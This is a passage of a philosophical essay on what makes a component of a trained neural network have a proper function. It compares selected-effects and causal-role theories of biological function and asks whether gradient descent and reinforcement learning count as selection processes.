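# Proper function in trained AI systems: what a learned component is supposed to do

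## What it means for a part to have a function

A thing's proper function is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to what it merely does. Philosophers of biology developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to make sense of statements such as "the heart is for pumping blood", and they still disagree about what makes such statements true. Researchers now make the same kind of statement about artificial neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure sets rather than a programmer. Researchers who take trained networks apart report that one part is for detecting curves in images, another keeps track of a game board, and another copies names.

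The name-copying case comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to somebody, the model predicts "Mary" as the next word. Researchers traced much of this ability to a few attention heads, which are units that carry information between positions in a text. They called these heads name movers because each copies a name from earlier in the sentence to the position where the model makes its prediction. If such a head copies "John", it seems natural to say that the head has made a mistake. But no engineer wrote the head, and nobody knew it existed until researchers looked for it. A can opener that doesn't open cans is a bad one because somebody made it to open cans. If the head can also fail at its job, something other than a maker's plan must have given it that job.

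### What a heart does, and what it is for

A heart pumps blood, but it also makes a thumping noise, warms the chest a little and adds about 300 grams to the body's weight. A complete list of the things a heart does would not show why pumping is its function and the others are not.

One reason to single out pumping as the heart's function is that it contributes to something else the body can do. Pumping gets oxygen to tissues far from the lungs, and the heart's noise doesn't contribute to this. This claim is about how the body works now, so it would be just as true of a heart that came into existence this morning.

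Saying that the heart is supposed to pump goes further than saying what it does or contributes, because the statement stays true of a heart in cardiac arrest, which neither pumps nor contributes anything. It also distinguishes the heart's noise, which is an accidental by-product of pumping, from cardiac arrest, which is a malfunction. A heart can fail to pump enough blood without malfunctioning. If a wound has drained most of the body's blood, a healthy heart still contracts as hearts always have, but it moves little blood because little is left to pump, not because the heart is defective.

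The philosopher Justin Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, follows Karen Neander in separating this proper sense of "function" from a minimal sense, in which a part's functions are just the activities its structure permits. A kneecap, for example, permits the knee to extend. Crushing it changes which activities it permits, but in the minimal sense nothing has malfunctioned. Garson thinks many disputes about function come from people having different senses in mind without noticing.

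Garson uses "supposed to" to mean only that the part can fail to function. The phrase doesn't imply anything about what ought to happen or what would be good. For example, a mosquito's mouthparts have the proper function of drawing blood, whether or not anyone welcomes it.

### Selected effects

Larry Wright gave the debate its modern form in 1973 by proposing that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because hearts are there because they pump.

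According to the formula, a part's function explains why the part exists. Biologists who say that a zebra's stripes are for deterring biting flies mean to explain why zebras have stripes. A zebra's stripes can't deter flies until they exist, so the explanation refers to the stripes of earlier zebras. Those stripes kept flies off, and the zebras that had them left more offspring than zebras without stripes, which is part of the reason there are striped zebras now.

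Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan define a part's function by its history of selection, a view called the selected-effects, or etiological, account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reproduces Neander's 1991 version, in which an organ's proper function is whatever organs of that type did that helped the animal's ancestors reproduce and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ.

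*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a broader account, in which an item can have a function F in two ways. The item may be a copy of earlier items that did F, and exist partly because they did F. Or a device whose function is F may have produced the item as its normal means of doing F, in which case the item's function is derived. For example, a chameleon's skin may form a pattern that no chameleon has had before, but the pattern's function is still concealment, because that is the function of the mechanism that produced it.

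Millikan denies that Wright's own account was historical. Wright allowed that X might be there now because X's do Z now. Millikan objects that he did not explain how a fact about the present could cause something to be there already.

A historical definition of function needs a limit on how far back the history goes. Selection once maintained the wings of the emu's ancestors for flight, but nobody thinks an emu's wings are malfunctioning. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore count only recent selection.

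If functions are facts about natural selection, one objection runs, then William Harvey could not have known what he was talking about when he discovered the heart's function two centuries before Darwin. Millikan answers that the definition is a theory of what people were talking about when they used the word, not an analysis of what they had in mind. In the same way, "water is H2O" is a theory about a substance that people could recognise before there was any chemistry. This seems right, and it implies that a researcher may correctly identify the function of a head in a trained network without having any view about the process that gave the head that function.

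### Causal roles

Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected the question that Wright was trying to answer. Philosophers had assumed that we ascribe a function to something in order to explain why it is there. Cummins thought this works for the pointer on a sundial, which is there because somebody believed it would cast a useful shadow. Naming the pointer's function gives that person's reason for putting it there. But nobody put hearts in vertebrates, and he argued that what a heart does is causally irrelevant to its being there, and that any other pump would have circulated the blood.

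What one can explain by appeal to the heart's pumping is the behaviour of the system that contains the heart. So Cummins defined functions by their place in that sort of explanation. Take a system with some capacity, and an account of how the system comes to have it. Relative to that account, a part has the function of doing F if and only if:

1. the part is able to do F in the system, and
2. the account is adequate, and it relies in part on the part's ability to do F.

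His model is an assembly line. The line can build a car because each station can do one small task and the tasks follow a certain order. A welder may also whistle, but whistling does not help explain how the line builds cars, so it is not the welder's function on the line.

The definition seems too broad, because almost any effect of a part contributes to some capacity that one can find. Cummins raised this problem himself, using the characteristic noise of the circulatory system. The heart's beat accounts for the throb in that noise, so by the definition the heart should have the function of throbbing. He replied that such an analysis is hardly worth giving. An analysis into parts is more valuable when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the ability they explain and different in kind from it, and when much of the explanation lies in how the parts fit together. Explaining a noise as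 a combination of other noises meets none of these criteria well. Cummins admitted that the criteria distinguish analyses only by degree.

His attack on Wright is less damaging to Neander and Millikan, because the pumping of earlier hearts did help cause a given heart to be there, even though its own pumping did not. Garson still concedes part of the point. He doubts that selection can explain why a particular zebra has stripes, and holds that it explains only why stripes occur among zebras at all.

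### The heart that cannot pump

The two accounts differ on a heart too diseased to pump. Cummins wrote that if the function of something in a system is to pump, "then it must be capable of pumping". The diseased heart cannot pump, so on the causal-role account pumping is not its function, and the heart has not failed at anything.

On the selected-effects account, a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Its function depends on what earlier hearts did, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition, and neither settles the other. Millikan objects to every definition of function in terms of present abilities because it leaves out defective cases. A defective heart belongs to the same category as working hearts because of its descent. Resemblance is not enough, since a piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being a defective oar.

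A defender of causal roles can restore the notion of malfunction in several ways, one of which is to appeal to what people want. A physician wants the patient to live, and by that standard the heart is failing. Cummins mentions a related move in a footnote. He allows that a device meant to prevent accidents may have that function even if it cannot perform it, but he sets aside the intentions of designers and users as irrelevant to the science he is describing. The drawback of appealing to what people want is that the failure then depends on the interests of whoever is studying the heart. For a pathologist who wants to know how hearts like this one cause death, the same heart plays exactly the role the analysis assigns it.

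A better reply, which Christopher Boorse and others have defended in different forms, is statistical: a part malfunctions when it does something other than what parts of its type typically do. This definition does not depend on anyone's wishes. Millikan's paper gives two arguments against it. First, typical items may fail. Most mating displays may well fail to attract a mate, but that is still their function. Second, "typically" needs a set of conditions to average over. If somebody threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be lethal, but the functions of the remaining mouse's parts would not change. Choosing the right conditions means going back to those in which the part actually helped, so the definition again depends on history. The difficulty is worse for an attention head, because there may be no others of its type to compare it with, and averaging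 over the texts it handles requires first specifying which texts.

Another option is to do without a notion of malfunction grounded in nature, as Paul Davies holds biology can. If he is right, researchers could presumably do the same for networks, and say only that an attention head did not do on a particular sentence what it does on most.

The claim that only selection yields malfunction without appeal to anyone's interests therefore depends on the case against the statistical account, which is strong, though not everyone accepts it. Some philosophers have a further reason to want functions that don't depend on anyone's interests. In teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on functions, so these theories would be circular if the functions depended in turn on what somebody thinks or wants.

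*Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) raises several objections to the selected-effects account. First, on this account, an organ that arises by a new mutation has no function when it first appears, however much it helps the organism. Second, what a part does for the organism now has no bearing on its function, which looks like the wrong result for anyone who wants to know how the organism stays alive. Third, natural selection only lets through or blocks traits that already work, so the account seems to presuppose the activity it should explain. The second objection is the easiest to meet, since one can describe what a part does now in Cummins's terms and keep the selected-effects account for what the part is supposed to do. The first is harder, because defenders have to accept that the new organ begins as a lucky accident and acquires a function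 only when its effects start to keep it around.

### Boorse's gas leak

If a part has a function whenever its effects keep it around, far too many things have functions. Boorse made this objection to Wright in 1976, using the example of a scientist whose hose leaks poisonous gas. The gas knocks out the scientist, and anyone else who comes to repair the hose, before they can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak. By Wright's formula, releasing gas is therefore the leak's function, and a leak that let people get close enough to mend it would count as defective.

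The point about the gas also holds in other cases. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's examples, in which a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one. The small rock would wash away without the large rock on top of it, so holding up the large rock explains why the small rock is there.

Millikan's account excludes both cases by restricting which things can have functions. A hose leak is not a copy of earlier leaks that gassed their repairers, and no device whose function is to gas people produced it. The small rock has no ancestors. Neander's definition excludes both even more plainly because it requires the selection of genes.

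The copying requirement may still be too loose. Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals can probably undergo a kind of natural selection, and Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. Both cases involve copies and effects that explain how many copies there are, yet a crystal that does not split has not malfunctioned. The requirement also excludes some things that one might want to include.

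### Garson's generalised account

Brain connections and learned behaviours can be selected for what they do without making copies of themselves. Early in life a brain forms more connections than it will keep, and which ones last depends partly on what they do, since connections that fire together with their neighbours tend to survive. Trial-and-error learning also selects among behaviours. In Garson's example, an infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a soft one, and the piercing cry becomes the habit. It seems right to say that the cry is for getting the father's attention, and that the infant still cries this way because it got his attention in the past.

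*A generalized selected effects theory of function* (Garson, 2016) defines function to cover these cases along with hearts and stripes. A trait's function is whatever activity led, within a population, to the differential reproduction or differential retention of the things that have the trait. Differential retention means that one thing lasts longer than others because of something it does. The reason to accept the older account was that selection explains why a part is there and also allows for the part to malfunction. Garson's main argument is that retention does both without copies, so requiring copies is arbitrary.

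Brandon Conley explains functions in the brain more conservatively. He points out that Millikan's derived functions already cover them, because a connection between neurons can inherit a function from the evolved mechanism that sorts connections, with no need for a new kind of selection. Garson replies that requiring copying was supposed to exclude trivial cases, but it does not exclude the clay crystals and ball bearings.

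The words "within a population" exclude Boorse's leak, which did not outlast any rival leaks, but "population" itself needed a more careful definition. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, yet nobody thinks the function of hardness is to resist erosion. Garson first answered that rocks on a beach are not a population, because how fast one erodes makes no difference to the others. Neander then asked him about a pile of rocks that grind against one another. Garson responded by requiring each member to interact with many others, not only its neighbours, and critics offered a rockfall and a rock tumbler as counterexamples. His 2024 definition adds a shared resource. A population is now a collection of individuals of the same type that affect one another's chances of persisting, surviving or reproducing because each one's use of some common resource affects the others' ability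 to use it. This excludes rocks in a tumbler, which are not using up a resource, and includes animals at a waterhole, whether they crowd one another out or help one another drink.

Dussault (2026) objects to this revision in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition*, arguing that the phrase "of the same type" is either arbitrary or loose enough to let one species acquire functions by outcompeting another. He would admit only processes of "selection for service". So many revisions are grounds for suspicion about the definition, though each one answered a definite counterexample and left the cases Garson cared about unaffected. Whether neural network training satisfies the definition is a separate question, and the difficulty will lie in its mention of populations and resources.

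On this account, a single part can acquire conflicting functions from different processes. Evolution gave the brain's reward system the function of pursuing food and sex, and a history with cocaine may give it the function of pursuing cocaine instead of food and sex. Harriet Fagerberg sees this as an objection to the theory. Garson accepts the conflict and notes that older versions face it too, since selection among groups can favour a trait that selection among individuals disfavours.

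### The parts of a network and how training changes them

A network's weights are the numbers set by training. GPT-2 small has about 124 million of them. The program turns input text into lists of numbers and passes these through a series of layers, where it multiplies them by weights, adds the results and applies simple fixed operations. The intermediate numbers, called activations, vary with the text, while the weights stay the same until somebody trains the network further.

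Training needs a measure of how bad an output is, and this is the loss. For a language model the usual loss on one word is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave "Mary" a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.5 it would be about 0.69. (Models in fact predict tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) The training program then works out, for every weight at once, how much the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. The list of these rates is the gradient. A gradient step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

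new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, is a small number the engineers choose. If the loss rises at a rate of 0.5 as a weight increases, a learning rate of 0.1 changes that weight from 0.80 to 0.75. Training starts from random weights and repeats this step many times on different batches of data. This procedure is called gradient descent.

Language models are trained in stages. In pre-training, they learn to predict the next piece of text in enormous quantities of ordinary writing. Preference tuning comes later and raises the probability of outputs that human or automated judges prefer. Developers often do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a grader gives it a score called a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade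 without relying on a judge's preferences, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests. Unlike pre-training, which supplies the correct next piece of text at each position, reinforcement learning supplies only the score, so whatever the model did to earn a high score becomes more probable. The reward environment consists of the tasks, data, graders and rules that determine what training reinforces.

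A component is any part of the trained network that somebody might assign a function to. The smallest is a single weight. A neuron is a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and produces one activation. An attention head is larger. Each head in GPT-2 small has roughly 200,000 weights, and the model has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. A direction is a pattern across many activations, which may be strong when a text is in French, for example, and weak otherwise. A circuit is a group of heads, neurons or both that carry out a task together.

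The engineers who built GPT-2 small decided that it would have 144 attention heads, but not what each head would do. Circuits and directions are not in the program's design, so researchers have to find them in the finished network. A gradient step changes each of a head's 200,000 weights separately, according to that weight's effect on the loss, rather than treating the head as a unit.

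## Whether training is a selection process

On the selected-effects account, a part gets its function from a history of selection. For attention heads to have functions on this account, training must either be a selection process or confer functions as selection does.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, quotes the geneticist Richard Lewontin's standard 1970 definition of natural selection. It requires that individuals in a population differ, that their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. In non-biological terms, variants differ in their effects, and some last or spread because of those differences.

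### Effects, retention and variation in gradient descent

Gradient descent plainly involves differences in effect, since different weights give different losses.

Training also involves something like retention. In a network with a single weight w and a loss of ½(w − 2)², the loss is lowest when w is 2, and the gradient is w − 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step from w = 0 moves the weight by 0.2, while a step from w = 1.9 moves it by 0.01. The weight therefore leaves bad values quickly and stays near the good one. Arthur calls this differential persistence and bases his account of selection on it.

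But a weight can persist without training having kept it for its effects. A weight that makes no difference to the loss has zero gradient, so it stays where it is too. The useful weight differs because the gradient would push it back if something disturbed it. In the example, a useful weight moved from 2 to 2.5 would return to 2, whereas one that doesn't affect the loss would stay at 2.5.

Variation is harder to find in training, which usually works on one network rather than a population. At each step, the program computes one new setting of the weights from the old one, rather than trying several and keeping the best.

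*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) and *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) both locate the variants inside the network. The weights start at random values, and a large network has far more of them than its task needs, so some patterns of weights will be slightly useful by chance. Gradient descent then amplifies those patterns and diminishes the others. This is a fair description of early training, but nothing renews the supply of random patterns, and Arthur doesn't count filtering a fixed stock as cumulative selection. His example is a cylinder fitted with finer and finer meshes, which let only the smallest beads reach the bottom but don't make any bead smaller. Unlike the meshes, gradient descent changes what it works on, so it can build patterns that were not in the original stock, but this also makes it less like choosing from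 a stock.

Arthur himself attributes the variation to the random sample of training data used at each step, which makes the weights jitter as they move. He concludes that gradient descent is a form of cumulative selection, with the network's weights as the features that vary. But training doesn't need this jitter. The one-weight example contains no randomness, and the weight still ends up at 2. Arthur concedes that the gradient biases the variation, but replies that selective breeding is biased too. Breeding differs from gradient descent, however, because a breeder chooses among animals that already exist.

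He has a better argument that selection doesn't need a population. It uses a combination lock with 23 letter wheels and one correct phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit the phrase, but only about ten minutes if they left each wheel alone once it showed the right letter. There is only one lock and it never reproduces, yet the right letters are there because they matched. Many philosophers of biology would not call this selection, because they think selection by definition happens to populations. Even if they are wrong, the lock's wheels land on wrong letters as well as right ones, and gradient descent has no equivalent to this.

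### Kingsbury's argument about learning

Philosophers debated whether learning is a kind of selection before anyone raised the question for neural networks. David Papineau suggested that it is, to explain how learned beliefs could have functions. Justine Kingsbury argued in 2008 that much learning is not selection.

Kingsbury uses a definition from David Hull and two colleagues. It says that selection consists of repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with an environment, in which the interaction causes some variants to leave more copies than others. She accepts rough copies, requiring only that the later item shares properties with the earlier one, that the earlier one caused it to exist, and that it would have lacked some of the shared properties if the earlier one had lacked them.

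Some learning probably passes this test. For example, a pigeon in a box pecks at various things, including a button that releases food. It comes to peck the button more often, and its other behaviours gradually stop.

A gardener's trial and error is harder to fit to the definition of selection. Suppose the gardener has several ideas about how to grow tomatoes, drops the ones that fail and modifies the ones that half work. The ideas seem to have descendants until the gardener reaches one that works and keeps believing it. That idea survives but has no descendants, so by the definition it has failed to reproduce. Kingsbury thinks the case might still count as selection if each planting, or each time the gardener thinks of the idea, is treated as a copy of the last. She concludes only that such learning may be selection.

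Learning from testimony fails the test. Someone can learn that Paris is the capital of France by reading it, without first considering any other city. In that case, there were no rival beliefs from which this one could have been selected.

Kingsbury also considers the fallback view that learning selects concepts and a belief gets its function from the concepts in it. She doubts that learning selects concepts, but her main reply is that even if it did, beliefs would not acquire functions as a result, because a whole doesn't get a function from the functions of its parts. Suppose that a blade, a cog and a handle from other machines fell together by accident and formed something that could open cans. Each part would keep its own function, but the whole would not be for opening cans.

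Pre-training is more like learning a fact by reading it than learning a behavior through trial and reward. The training text supplies the right next word, so the gradient can raise that word's probability however low it was, and the network doesn't have to produce it first.

Successive versions of a network trained by gradient descent meet all of Kingsbury's conditions for a lineage. After each step, the network shares nearly all its properties with the previous version, exists because of that version, and would have been different if that version had been different. But the definition requires some versions to leave more copies than others, and in gradient descent each version has exactly one successor.

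Her can-opener argument applies to circuits. A circuit doesn't get a function merely because each of its heads has one. This is less of a problem for networks than for beliefs, because the loss depends on what the heads do together. If training can give functions to heads, it can presumably give one to the circuit directly.

### Does it matter that the changes are not random?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection. Training is more likely to retain configurations of weights that reduce prediction error, so they take a configuration's function to be its role in lowering the loss. The crucial disanalogy, they say, is that mutations are random, whereas weights are "adjusted in the direction of lower loss". They think this difference is irrelevant to theories that base content on function, because evolution and training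 are both forms of optimisation, and optimisation creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

This seems right about randomness, but there is a better reason for it. A mutation's usefulness helps explain why it spreads but not why it arose, whereas in gradient descent a change's usefulness helps explain why it happened at all. A weight's effects therefore explain more of its value than a gene's effects explain of the gene. If functions are effects that explain why something is there, directed change should strengthen the case for functions in networks.

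Selected-effects functions depend on what earlier items actually did, whereas a gradient step depends on how the loss would respond to a small change. When a weight first moves from 0 to 0.2, the new value has not yet done anything. In this respect it is like a new mutation that has yet to acquire a function. On the next batch the new value does have effects, and the next gradient depends on them. Over thousands of steps, the weight's value comes to depend heavily on what its earlier values did.

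Another reason to discount randomness is that selection among small random variations moves a population in roughly the direction that gradient descent would.

Suppose that instead of one network with one weight there is a large population of them, whose weights follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.1. Let each network leave offspring in proportion to exp(−loss), so that a lower loss means more offspring. With the loss ½(w − 2)², fitness is itself a bell curve, centred on 2 with variance 1. Multiplying the two curves gives the next generation, whose mean is an average of the two centres, each weighted by one over its variance:

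new mean = (10 × 0 + 1 × 2) / (10 + 1) = 2/11 ≈ 0.18

A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 takes a single network from 0 to 0.2. The agreement improves as the steps shrink. If the variance and the learning rate are both 0.01, selection moves the mean to 0.0198 and the gradient step moves the weight to 0.02. In general, when the variance σ² is small,

change in mean ≈ σ² × slope of log fitness

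When log fitness is the negative of the loss, the population mean moves down the gradient of the loss, and the variance scales each step as the learning rate does in gradient descent.

The two results are the same, but the processes differ. No individual network's weight changed in the population. The mean rose because networks with higher weights had more offspring. Selection also reduced the variance from 0.1 to about 0.09, so without new mutations the mean would reach only 1.0 after ten generations, whereas ten gradient steps would bring the single network's weight to 1.3.

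A similar result holds without a population. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a procedure that mutates a single network. The program adds a small random number to every weight and computes the new loss. If the loss has not risen, it keeps the change. If the loss has risen, it keeps the change with a probability that falls as the rise gets larger, and otherwise restores the old weights. They proved that as the mutations shrink, the network follows gradient descent with random noise. Averaging over many runs from the same starting point removes the noise and leaves plain gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the mutations and β measures how strictly the program rejects harmful ones. In their simulations, the match also appeared with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow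 and deep networks.

A single run of mutation and rejection looks very different from a run of gradient descent, even though the two agree on average. In the one-weight example, suppose the mutations have a typical size of 0.01 and β is 2. Starting from w = 0, the weight drifts towards 2 by an average of 0.0002 per trial, while the random movement in a single trial is about fifty times larger. The drift would take roughly 2,500 trials to catch up with the accumulated noise.

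### A derivation on LessWrong and its critics

*Genes did misalignment first* cites a related derivation by Oly Sourbut, published on the forum LessWrong, for the conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent are equivalent. In Sourbut's simplest model, a parent produces one perfect copy and one mutant. The mutation is equally likely to point in any direction, and the mutant is more likely to beat the copy the greater its advantage in fitness. As mutations become very small, the average step points exactly along the gradient of fitness.

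The derivation depends on simplifying assumptions, and Sourbut says real natural selection does not fully satisfy any of them. It assumes that fitness stays fixed whatever other organisms do, that the genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers, and that mutations are infinitesimal and have no preferred direction. It also assumes that there are only one or two individuals at a time and that they never exchange genes. Sourbut relaxes these last two assumptions by letting each mutation either spread to the whole population or die out before the next arises, or by letting genes mix freely throughout the population. All versions leave out the formation of new species.

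One critic objected that the losing mutant isn't a real competitor. In biology, selection means that some individuals leave more descendants than average. Sourbut's model always has exactly one descendant, determined by generating a "candidate descendant", comparing it with its parent and perhaps discarding it. Sourbut answered that the model can also be read as describing whole populations, with the parent type and the mutant type competing until one takes over. This meets the objection only for the selection side of the comparison, because ordinary gradient descent still has neither a rejected candidate nor a losing population.

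The critic also pointed out that noise in training comes from sampling data, which can push two weights up or down together, whereas noise in the evolutionary model comes from mutations that are equally likely in every direction, so the two weights would vary independently. Sourbut thinks a model with a varying environment could reproduce the correlations seen in training.

The most damaging objection is that selection's drift along the gradient is weak evidence that gradient descent is a kind of selection. Almost any search method will drift this way if it has no preferred direction of its own and gets information about fitness only by comparing nearby points, because only the gradient then distinguishes one direction from another. The derivations do show that trying small changes at random and computing the best one give much the same result on average, but they don't show that gradient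 descent selects among competing variants.

### Functions without rivals

Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, answer Kingsbury with Garson's argument that retention is enough without copying. In their example, a rat is in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red things and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers feeding. Eating red things brings a reward and trying to eat blue things doesn't, so the brain keeps the first connection and eliminates the second. Neither connection has copied itself, but the surviving one now has the function of causing feeding.

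Garson and Papineau still require a population, even if only of two connections, so that rocks on a beach don't count as having functions. It isn't clear that a network contains such a population. One could argue that its components compete for the remaining error. Suppose the output is the sum of two weights, a and b, and the target is 2. If a is already 2 and b is 0, there is no gradient on b, because a has removed the error b needed in order to grow. That error resembles the shared resource in Garson's latest definition. But if both weights start at 0, gradient descent raises both to 1, and neither outlasts the other. GPT-2 small also finishes training with the same 144 heads it had at the start. So at best, training satisfies the definition only in some cases, although in every case the weights have their values because of their effects.

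Garson and Papineau think that some learning isn't selection. When a dog learns that a bell comes before food, the connection between the relevant neurons strengthens because they are active together, whatever effect this has. Garson and Papineau derive the new connection's function from that of the evolved mechanism that formed it. Gradient descent differs from the dog's learning because the changes it makes depend on their effects.

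Nicholas Shea drops the requirement of selection. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) reports that he lists the ways in which a feature can come to persist because of its effects, which he calls stabilisation, rather than looking for one definition that covers every function and excludes Boorse's gas leak. Natural selection is one way and learning from feedback is another, and in both cases the feature has the function of producing the effects that stabilised it. A third way is for a behaviour to help the organism survive. A review of Shea's book, *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, gives the example of earthworms, whose burrowing makes the soil better for them.

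Shea includes learning on his list because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can reliably bring about the same outcome in varying circumstances, often by using representations. He was writing about organisms, but his reason doesn't obviously depend on the system being alive. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to language models. Training determines which dispositions persist in a model, as natural selection does in a population, and in both cases this history sets the standard for success.

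Butlin explicitly extends the idea to machine learning. He thinks the analogy between selection and learning is imperfect, but that both kinds of process, when they create functions, share five elements. The first column of the table lists them, and the other two apply them to a zebra's stripes and a name mover head.

| Element | Zebra stripes | Name mover head |
|---|---|---|
| An entity with features that can be kept or modified | The zebra population | The network and its weights |
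| An environment | Grassland with biting flies | The training text and training program |
| Inputs from the environment | The conditions each generation meets | A passage of text |
| Outputs | What striped and plain zebras do to flies | Probabilities for the next word |
| Feedback that determines which features last | Numbers of offspring | The loss and its gradient |

The scheme does not require rivals. The entity is a population in the zebra example but a single system in the network example. Butlin discusses AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that learned from labelled pictures. Patterns of activity inside it came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training tended to preserve the weights through which those patterns produced the label "panda". Butlin thinks this is enough for parts of AlexNet to have functions, although he denies that the whole system has goals.

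The five elements can't be sufficient, because Boorse's gas leak seems to have them all. The hose is an entity with a feature that someone could modify, the people who come to mend it are inputs, the gas is an output, and the people's collapse determines that the leak stays. Butlin excludes the leak on two further grounds. Learning from feedback can produce complex adaptations by building on earlier ones, whereas the leak only persists. Also, every actual learning process is a product of evolution or design and has a function of its own, unlike the process that preserves the leak.

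Gradient descent passes both tests easily. The second test makes the functions of components depend partly on somebody having designed the training procedure to improve networks. Anyone who wants functions without designers would do better to rely on the first, though its boundary is somewhat vague because there is no sharp point at which improvements become cumulative. Still, the stabilisation view's criterion is whether a feature's effects, through feedback, explain why the system has kept it. The selected-effects account relied on the same criterion to distinguish the heart's pumping from its noise. Gradient descent meets it, so whether to call the process selection matters much less.

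### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is closer to selection in the strict sense. Its feedback scores only what the system has produced, so the system has to try things out.

In a common method for training language models, answers compete explicitly. The model answers the same question several times, and its answers differ because it picks words partly at random. Suppose the question is 17 × 23 and two of four answers give the correct figure, 391. A grader scores each correct answer 1 and each wrong one 0. The training program subtracts the group's average, 0.5, from each score, which leaves +0.5 for the correct answers and −0.5 for the wrong ones. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

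Here the answers are variants that arise partly by chance, affect the grader, and then become more or less frequent because of those effects. Each answer's chance of becoming more frequent also depends on the others. If all four answers had been correct, each would have counted for 0 and the program would have reinforced none of them. Probabilities must also add up to 1, so one answer can become more likely only if others become less likely. Candidate words compete for probability in pre-training too, but there the training text determines in advance which word is reinforced, and the other words are never tried.

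However, the variation is among the answers. The same weights produced all four, and a head that helped with a correct answer was probably active in the wrong ones as well. There was no other version of the head that did something different and was selected against. The answers are like the pigeon's pecks, and the head is like part of the pigeon's brain. If reinforcement learning selects anything in the strict sense, it selects ways of answering. A component's function still has to come from the gradient step that follows the grading. That step changes each weight according to how it affected the probabilities of the good and bad answers.

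Some training methods vary the weights themselves. Evolutionary strategies test many randomly altered versions of a network and move towards the ones that score best. Whitelam and colleagues cite work in which these strategies were competitive with gradient methods on hard reinforcement-learning problems. Such methods produce rival versions of the same head, but each version succeeds or fails along with the rest of its network.

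## Which parts training gives a function, and which are by-products

The loss measures only the whole network's predictions, so it isn't obvious how a single head or neuron could acquire a function of its own. The same question arises for hearts, because an animal lives or dies as a whole. Selection could still favour hearts for pumping because animals whose hearts pumped better left more offspring on average, whatever their other traits. Training usually has only one network, so it can't average across individuals in this way, but the gradient changes each weight according to that weight's own effect on the loss.

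This suggests a criterion for components. A component C has the function of doing F if

1. C's doing F lowered the loss during training, and
2. training kept or strengthened C for that reason.

A part that lowers the loss can still fail the second condition. If engineers wrote a copying device into a network by hand and never trained it, the device might lower the loss a great deal, but training would not be the reason it was there, so any function it had would come from the engineers.

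### Dividing up the credit

To apply the first condition, one has to work out which parts lowered the loss. For a small step there is a simple approximation:

change in loss ≈ sum over all weights of (gradient × change in weight)

Suppose a network has two weights with gradients of −2 and 0.5, and a training step raises both by 0.1. The first change lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.05, so the loss falls by 0.15 even though the second weight moved the wrong way. A weight can move the wrong way because the training program estimates the gradient from a small batch of data, and because most programs use momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier steps.

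In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) called this method loss change allocation and applied it to small image classifiers. At every training step, they computed how much each weight had contributed to the change in loss on the whole training set. The simple formula was too inaccurate for real training steps. For one ResNet trained on small photographs, it overstated the total fall in loss by about 1,190%. Evaluating the gradient at several points along each step reduced the error to 0.03%.

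Averaged over training, only 50% to 58% of the weights that had any effect helped at a given step, depending on the network, and the rest hurt. No small group of weights helped consistently either, since a typical weight helped in about half of the steps and hurt in the rest. In the ResNet, weights reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average.

So "lowered the loss during training" has to refer to a total over many steps. Even by that measure, the ResNet's first and last layers raised the loss in all ten runs. Yet the network can't classify anything without the last layer, which converts its activations into scores for the possible answers. When Lan and colleagues froze this layer at its random starting values, the network trained better. They suspected that the layer was reacting too late to changes elsewhere in the network, and it began to lower the loss when they reduced its momentum.

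Loss change allocation credits a weight only for changes in its value. A frozen layer therefore gets no credit, although every correct answer passes through it. It also fails the second condition, because no gradient would restore its weights if something disturbed them. Training adapted the other layers to whatever the frozen layer happened to compute. A trained weight that stays at a useful value gets no credit either, but it can still meet the second condition.

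A component whose weights changed a lot has not necessarily been "strengthened". Wang (2026), in *Training, learning and inference*, switched off parts of small language models before and after individual training steps, and found that how far a component's weights had moved did not reliably predict whether its relative contribution rose or fell.

### Which unit gets the credit

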